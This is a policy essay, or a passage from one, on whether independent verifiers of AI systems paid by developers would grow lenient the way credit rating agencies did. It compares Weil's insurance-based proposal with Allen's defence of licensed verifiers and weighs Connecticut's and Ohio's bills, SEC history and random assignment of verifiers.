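Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks these schemes would reward lenient verifiers. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he points out that developers would typically choose their own IVO and pay its fees. An IVO that failed too many systems would lose customers to one that passed them. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, because bond issuers chose and paid them and could look for the one that offered the best grade.

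A government license might not solve the problem. To catch a lenient verifier, the government would have to second-guess its technical judgments, but supporters of IVOs say governments lack the expertise to regulate AI directly. Weil argues that a state able to recruit enough experts to police the verifiers would have much less reason to use them.

Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check the systems. An insurer that approved a dangerous system would have to pay for the harm. The history of Underwriters Laboratories supports his argument, because it gained its reputation while it answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil says this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want strict testing. But frontier AI can injure people who never bought or used it.

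Weil accepts that insurers would pay too little attention to the most extreme disasters, because the losses would bankrupt them anyway. For those risks, he would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Allen replies that IVOs differ from rating agencies in three ways. They would operate under a public license, whereas the rating agencies were "supervised by no one". Their staff could not work for or own shares in the companies they verified. And an insurer that relied on a verification would still risk its own money, so it would have a reason to notice if an IVO was too lenient.

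### Whether the reply succeeds

The claim about supervision is roughly right for the years before the crisis, but not literally true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recognized certain rating agencies since 1975, though it did little to oversee them. In 2006 Congress gave it the power to register and examine them. The main agencies registered in 2007, after they had rated most of the mortgage securities that later failed.

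The period after the crisis is a better test of whether supervision works. Congress strengthened the SEC's powers in 2010, but a witness before the House Financial Services Committee (2021) still listed payment by issuers among the rating industry's fundamental problems and warned of "rate shopping". Segram (2026) wrote that ratings of private loans had raised the same questions about who pays and how agencies manage the conflict of interest. These concerns don't prove that recent ratings are wrong, but they suggest that a license and a regulator do not remove the incentive to please a client.

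The ban on owning shares does not remove it either, because the IVO's income still comes from fees. Allen writes that both state texts contain the ban, but under the IVO section of the Connecticut act, each applicant only has to describe its own policies on independence and conflicts of interest. The state can drop an IVO that isn't independent. Allen also says the state sets the outcomes, but each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk.

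How strict an IVO would be depends largely on its chance of losing its license. For example, an IVO that earns $500,000 a year from each of 20 developers has $10 million in yearly fees. If it fails a weak system, it may lose that client's $500,000. If passing the system creates a 2 percent chance of losing its license, the expected cost is $200,000, so the IVO would expect to earn more by passing it. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost rises to $1 million, and the IVO would expect to earn more by failing the system.

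Connecticut's approach partly answers Weil's point about expertise. The state can drop an IVO if a verified model causes harm that the verification should have prevented and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Officials could therefore investigate after an injury instead of having to predict which models are dangerous. This could work for common harms, such as bad advice from chatbots. It is much less useful for the catastrophic risks in the federal bill, because officials might not learn that a verifier was too lenient until a catastrophe had happened.

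Allen's point about insurers is his best, but it has an important exception. Investors who bought badly rated mortgage securities had their own money at risk too, and many relied on the ratings anyway. Segram reports that UBS's chair accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage" in private loans. Insurers usually need less capital for highly rated investments, so a generous rating can benefit the insurer that relies on it. Ohio's presumption could have a similar effect. If a certificate from a lenient IVO defeated most claims against a developer, the developer's insurer would have little reason to complain.

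Under AIUC-1 or the California law, an insurer gets no such benefit. It has to pay valid claims whether or not the system passed, so it has a reason to reject certificates from verifiers whose clients cause many losses. Weil's objection is therefore strongest against Ohio's bill, weaker against Connecticut's act and weakest where verification affects only the price of insurance. Even there, competition could lead insurers to lower their standards, as happened when cyber insurers competed for customers who disliked intrusive checks. Weil's own proposal has the same weakness, and he acknowledges that having money at risk is not enough for good verification.

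Business customers could also demand strict verification. Weil worries about outsiders whom a model might injure, but standard contracts leave the deployer with most of the cost of such injuries. A furniture store whose policy has CG 40 47 attached could lose $500,000 if its chatbot gives bad instructions, so it should prefer a model that passed a strict test. The store would need a way to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, such as a public record of the harm caused by the models each IVO had approved.

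### Who should choose the verifier

Developers may have to pay for verification even if they do not choose who does it. Credit rating agencies originally charged investors. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that they began charging issuers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, partly because investors could use ratings that others had paid for. Charging issuers also helped the agencies assess non-public information. An AI verifier would face both problems, because competitors would want the result for free once one insurer had paid to test a popular model, and a thorough test would require the developer's cooperation.

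One solution is for the developer to pay for verification while someone else picks the verifier. During the financial reforms of 2010, the US Senate proposed that a committee within the SEC assign rating agencies to new investment products at random. WatersTechnology's *Skepticism Greets US Senate’s Rating Agency Proposal* reported a lukewarm response from some in the industry. The final law directed the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never introduced such a system.

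Random assignment might be easier for AI, because Connecticut will have at most five IVOs and they will have no established business to lose. The department could assign each developer to one of them, so that an IVO would not lose a client by being strict. However, the IVOs would need to be able to test similar systems, and the act lets each one choose which risks it will verify. A developer might also not volunteer if it could not choose its verifier, especially since the legal benefit is so small.

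Even an honest verification of a model would give a deployer's insurer only part of the information it needs. Suppose a thorough test of a widely used model costs $500,000. Spread over 10,000 businesses, that is $50 each, but the test cannot show whether a particular store gave its chatbot the right product manuals or had staff check its answers. A $25,000 audit of each store could show this, but it would cost more than many small firms pay for their whole liability policy. For a small customer, the most an insurer can afford may be a shared test of the model and a short questionnaire about the store's practices.
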